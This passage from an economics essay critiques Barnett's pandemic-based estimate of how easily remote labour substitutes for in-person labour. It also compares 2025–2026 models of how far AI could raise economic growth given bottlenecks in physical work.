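A simplified calculation shows how these facts lead to a high elasticity. Suppose 5 of every 100 people worked at home before the pandemic and 35 did afterwards, and nobody lost a job. Remote labour would grow sevenfold and in-person labour would fall by about a third. With a set to 0.05 to match the starting point, the formula gives a fall in output of 28% at an elasticity of 0.5, 12% at 3 and 4% at 10. A fall of 9.2% corresponds to an elasticity of about 4. But millions of people also stopped working, so the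 move home must account for less than 9.2%, which implies a higher elasticity.

Barnett fitted the formula to US data since 2008 and got 12.9. He says to take that value with "a huge grain of salt" because the model isn't robust and covers one country. He relies more on the general point that output fell only modestly.

Barnett also used evidence from outside the pandemic. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labour is usually between 1 and 3, and perhaps about 4 after correcting for publication bias. He uses this as a stand-in for the elasticity between remote and in-person work because graduates are more likely to have jobs they can do remotely. The match is loose, since surgeons have degrees but work in person, and many call-centre agents could work from home but have no degree. His pessimistic value of 0.5 comes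 from studies of how people substitute between food and other goods.

### The same people doing the same tasks

An accountant who began working from home in March 2020 prepared the same accounts as before. In Barnett's fit to the data, this counts as one fewer in-person worker and one more remote worker. Because output hardly changed, the two kinds of labour look like close substitutes, but the accountant was only doing the same job in a different place. Barnett's forecast needs evidence about what happens when the economy gets far more accounting while the number of cooks and builders stays the same.

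The problem is that the fit and the forecast define R differently. In the fit, R is the number of people working at home, which was small in 2019 and jumped in 2020. In the forecast, R is the amount of work that people could do remotely. This is about a third of all tasks, most of which people did in offices in 2019. Under the forecast's definition, the accountant's work already counted as remote labour before the accountant moved home, so the move did not change R.

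By that definition, in-person labour fell, because restaurants, hotels and shops closed. With R fixed at 1 and a at 0.34, the formula produces a 9.2% fall in output if in-person labour drops by 13.3% at an elasticity of 0.5, or by 13.9% at an elasticity of 10. Nobody can measure labour in the spring of 2020 precisely enough to tell those two numbers apart. The output figures therefore fit Barnett's pessimistic scenario as well as his optimistic one, and provide almost no information about the elasticity his forecast depends on.

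Some remote work did replace in-person work in 2020. Doctors saw patients by video, and people bought online what they would have bought in a shop. These cases are better evidence for Barnett, but online shops still need warehouse staff and drivers, and Barnett accepts that a video appointment may be worse than an in-person one in ways that official output figures miss.

Other studies of the elasticity between home and office work mostly measure the accountant's kind of move. *“Potential Capital,” Working From Home, and Economic Resilience* (Eberly, Haskel and Mizen, 2021) uses data on 13 British industries to compare how much distancing, masks and similar measures raised the cost of using a workplace with how far firms shifted work to people's homes. Its estimates run from 1.1 to 3.3, and the lowest are too imprecise to rule out zero.

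Eberly and colleagues dealt separately with furloughed workers, whom the government paid not to work. Industries with a lot of customer contact furloughed more of their staff. Hotel workers, for example, produce nothing at home. The estimated elasticity rose when the researchers left out hotels and restaurants. It measures how easily work moves home where that is possible, which it rarely is in those industries.

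Davis, Ghent and Gregory (2020), in *The Work-from-Home Technology Boon and its Consequences*, estimated an elasticity of substitution of 3.6 between full days at home and full days in the office, for occupations that allow both. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.002 to 6.105. Before the pandemic, far more people worked at home occasionally than did so usually. They took this as evidence that home and office days are imperfect substitutes even for the same worker.

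| Source | Elasticity | What replaces what |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett's fit | 12.9 | People working at home for people at a workplace |
| Eberly and colleagues | 1.1 to 3.3 | Labour at home for labour at a workplace, by industry |
| Davis and colleagues | 3.6 | A worker's days at home for days in the office |
| Barnett's stand-in from wage studies | About 4 | Skilled workers for unskilled workers |
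| Barnett's pessimistic stand-in | 0.5 | Food for other goods |

None of these estimates measures whether more remote tasks can make up for a shortage of in-person ones. If home and office days are imperfect substitutes even when the same person does the same job, then remote work such as accounting is probably no better a substitute for in-person work such as bricklaying.

### Why output did not fall further

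The modest fall in output has more direct explanations. Eberly and colleagues calculated how much the people and equipment still in workplaces could have produced by themselves. Across seven rich countries, output fell by an average of 13% between the first and second quarters of 2020. They estimate that it would have fallen by 23% if nobody had worked from home, and that working from home roughly halved the fall in the United States. This is good evidence that the ability to work from home was valuable in an emergency, but it doesn't require remote tasks such as accounting to substitute for in-person tasks such as cooking.

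Eberly and colleagues also note that industries with low productivity, such as food, shrank most. When a waiter and a lawyer work the same hours, the lawyer usually adds more to measured output, so a lockdown that stops waiters from working reduces hours by a larger percentage than output. Someone who only counted workers would find that output held up surprisingly well and could mistake this for easy substitution.

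*Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a March 2025 reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave two further reasons why Barnett's fitted value is probably too high. The tasks that moved home were the easiest to move, so their success is poor evidence about the rest. The US government also spent heavily to support the economy, which the fit doesn't account for. This spending couldn't replace what closed businesses such as restaurants would have produced, but it kept people buying whatever the economy could still produce. The size of this effect is uncertain, but it clearly pushes the estimate upwards.

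Remote work may also have improved. In the model Davis and colleagues use, a lasting fourfold increase in days worked at home requires the productivity of work at home, relative to office work, to rise by 48% for less skilled workers and 82% for skilled ones. These figures depend heavily on the model. But if people got better at remote work as more of them did it, that improvement caused some of what Barnett attributes to a high elasticity.

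### An elasticity that falls as remote labour grows

The reply's main argument would apply even if Barnett had measured the elasticity correctly. An elasticity describes small changes around the current mix of labour. Barnett's formula assumes the elasticity stays the same when remote labour grows a thousandfold, far beyond anything in the data.

To show what could go wrong, *Comment on Barnett (2025)* divides the economy into accounting firms and bricklaying firms. Both use remote and non-remote labour, with remote work making up 75% of the inputs in accounting and 25% in bricklaying. Within a firm, one kind of labour can hardly replace the other (the elasticity of substitution is 0.01), but customers switch very readily between the two firms' services (the elasticity is 44).

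At first the whole economy has an elasticity of about 10, as in Barnett's optimistic scenario. As remote labour gets cheaper, accounting becomes relatively cheaper too, so customers buy more of it, and in-person workers move to accounting firms, where each of them supports more output. Once nearly everyone has moved, the economy can't adjust this way any further. The accounting firms still need some in-person labour for everything they produce, and extra remote labour is useless without it. Output levels off at about 2.3 times its starting level, compared with about 300 times in Barnett's version.

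The example starts with remote work at 42% of the economy, whereas Barnett's figure is 34%. If this were corrected and the initial elasticity kept near 10, output would stall at roughly 2.6 times its starting level, which changes little. A bigger weakness is the elasticity of 44, which means that customers regard a set of accounts and a garden wall as nearly interchangeable. Other versions in the reply use a customer elasticity of 10 and nearly separate kinds of firm, and in one of them output grows 50-fold before it stalls. The example therefore proves that a high elasticity can collapse, but not that it would collapse so early.

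It is also more complicated than necessary, because it starts from Barnett's initial elasticity of 10 and then describes how growth could stall anyway. If the 2020 data mostly reflect people doing the same tasks in a different place, there is little reason to accept that figure, and the bottleneck may have existed from the start.

The reply also disputes Barnett's pessimistic elasticity of 0.5. He took it from a paper on inflation policy in developing countries, which used values between 0.34 and 0.6 without solid estimates behind them. Studies of how US industries substitute between the goods they buy from one another find values much closer to zero. At an elasticity of 0.2, unlimited remote labour would raise output by only 11%. Firms may be able to change their methods more over several decades than these studies capture, but the true value could still be below 0.5.

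One of the reply's corrections strengthens Barnett's case. He gives every task equal weight, although remote work pays better than average. Setting a to 0.46, Dingel and Neiman's estimate of the share of wages that goes to teleworkable jobs, would raise the limit at an elasticity of 0.5 from about 1.5 to 1.9 times the starting level, before any workers changed jobs.

### Barnett's alternative reading

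Barnett himself suggests that output may instead have held up in 2020 because people could do a very large share of tasks remotely, and had worked in offices only for a small gain in productivity. If so, remote and in-person work need not be good substitutes. He argues that his conclusion hardly depends on which explanation is right, because if more tasks can be done remotely, AI could also take over more work.

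That is true if the conclusion is only that the effect would be large, but not if it is the tenfold increase he considers probable. At an elasticity of 0.5, with nobody changing jobs, output can grow to at most 1/(1 − a) times its starting level, where a is the share of work that is remote. If half of all work were remote, output would double. A tenfold increase would require 90% of work to be remote, which is hard to reconcile with workers' reports in 2020 that they could do about 40% of their tasks at home.

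The alternative reading fits better with the other evidence on remote work. The studies of engineers and call centres found that being near colleagues often helped, but that people could usually do the day's work without it. If most office work is like this, the small fall in output is unsurprising, and the remaining question is how much the economy depends on work that could not be done from home.

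### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Several economists have since modelled this kind of bottleneck, usually assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of less than 1. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". For example, a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports one of Jones's illustrative calculations. If AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs in the calculation, output rises by just 19%.

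Barnett's formula gives the same 19% if a is 0.5, remote labour is unlimited and the elasticity is 0.2. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would double. Much of the gap between the two forecasts therefore comes from the elasticity, which no one has measured well, during the pandemic or at any other time.

The history of computing is a reason not to assume a high elasticity, because computing became vastly cheaper while US growth stayed at about 2% a year. But people still have to decide what a computer should calculate, as Jones notes. They can do that remotely, so in Barnett's scenario AI would do it instead. That would remove many of the weak links that limited computing's effect on growth, though not those that require in-person work.

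*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses US data since 1950 to model automation that gradually spreads through both production and research. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last tasks holding back output have been automated. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". The result also relies on their assumption that every task is essential.

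Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti leave out digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment while the human workforce grows slowly. More digital workers would help with in-person work only if they had robots. Coey also argues that AI might make people better at the tasks it can't do itself, for example by guiding an inexperienced electrician through a repair, and this objection seems more important here. In Barnett's formula, with an elasticity of 0.5, doubling what each in-person worker gets done would raise the limit on output from about 1.5 to 3 times the starting level.

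The outcome also depends on how quickly displaced office workers can take up in-person jobs. *GATE* (2025), a fuller model from Epoch AI, assumes that all human labour can move immediately to the remaining tasks, which weakens the bottlenecks. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, displaced workers have to search for jobs in other occupations. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. An accountant who needs three years to become an electrician can't ease the shortage of electricians in the meantime, so Barnett's assumption that half of the displaced workers switch is more plausible over decades than over a few years.

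Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026). Barnett's tenfold increase in a decade would be near the top of that range.

How long in-person work would remain a bottleneck depends on how soon robots could do it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) works through an example in which automating physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as automating cognitive work. Machines take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. In between, people earn roughly half of all income, from physical jobs. But the example assumes that computing power grows by only about 22% a year. If it doubled every year, machines would take over cognitive work after about 3 years and physical work after about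 27, and the period in which people were needed mainly for in-person work would shrink from eight decades to a little over two.
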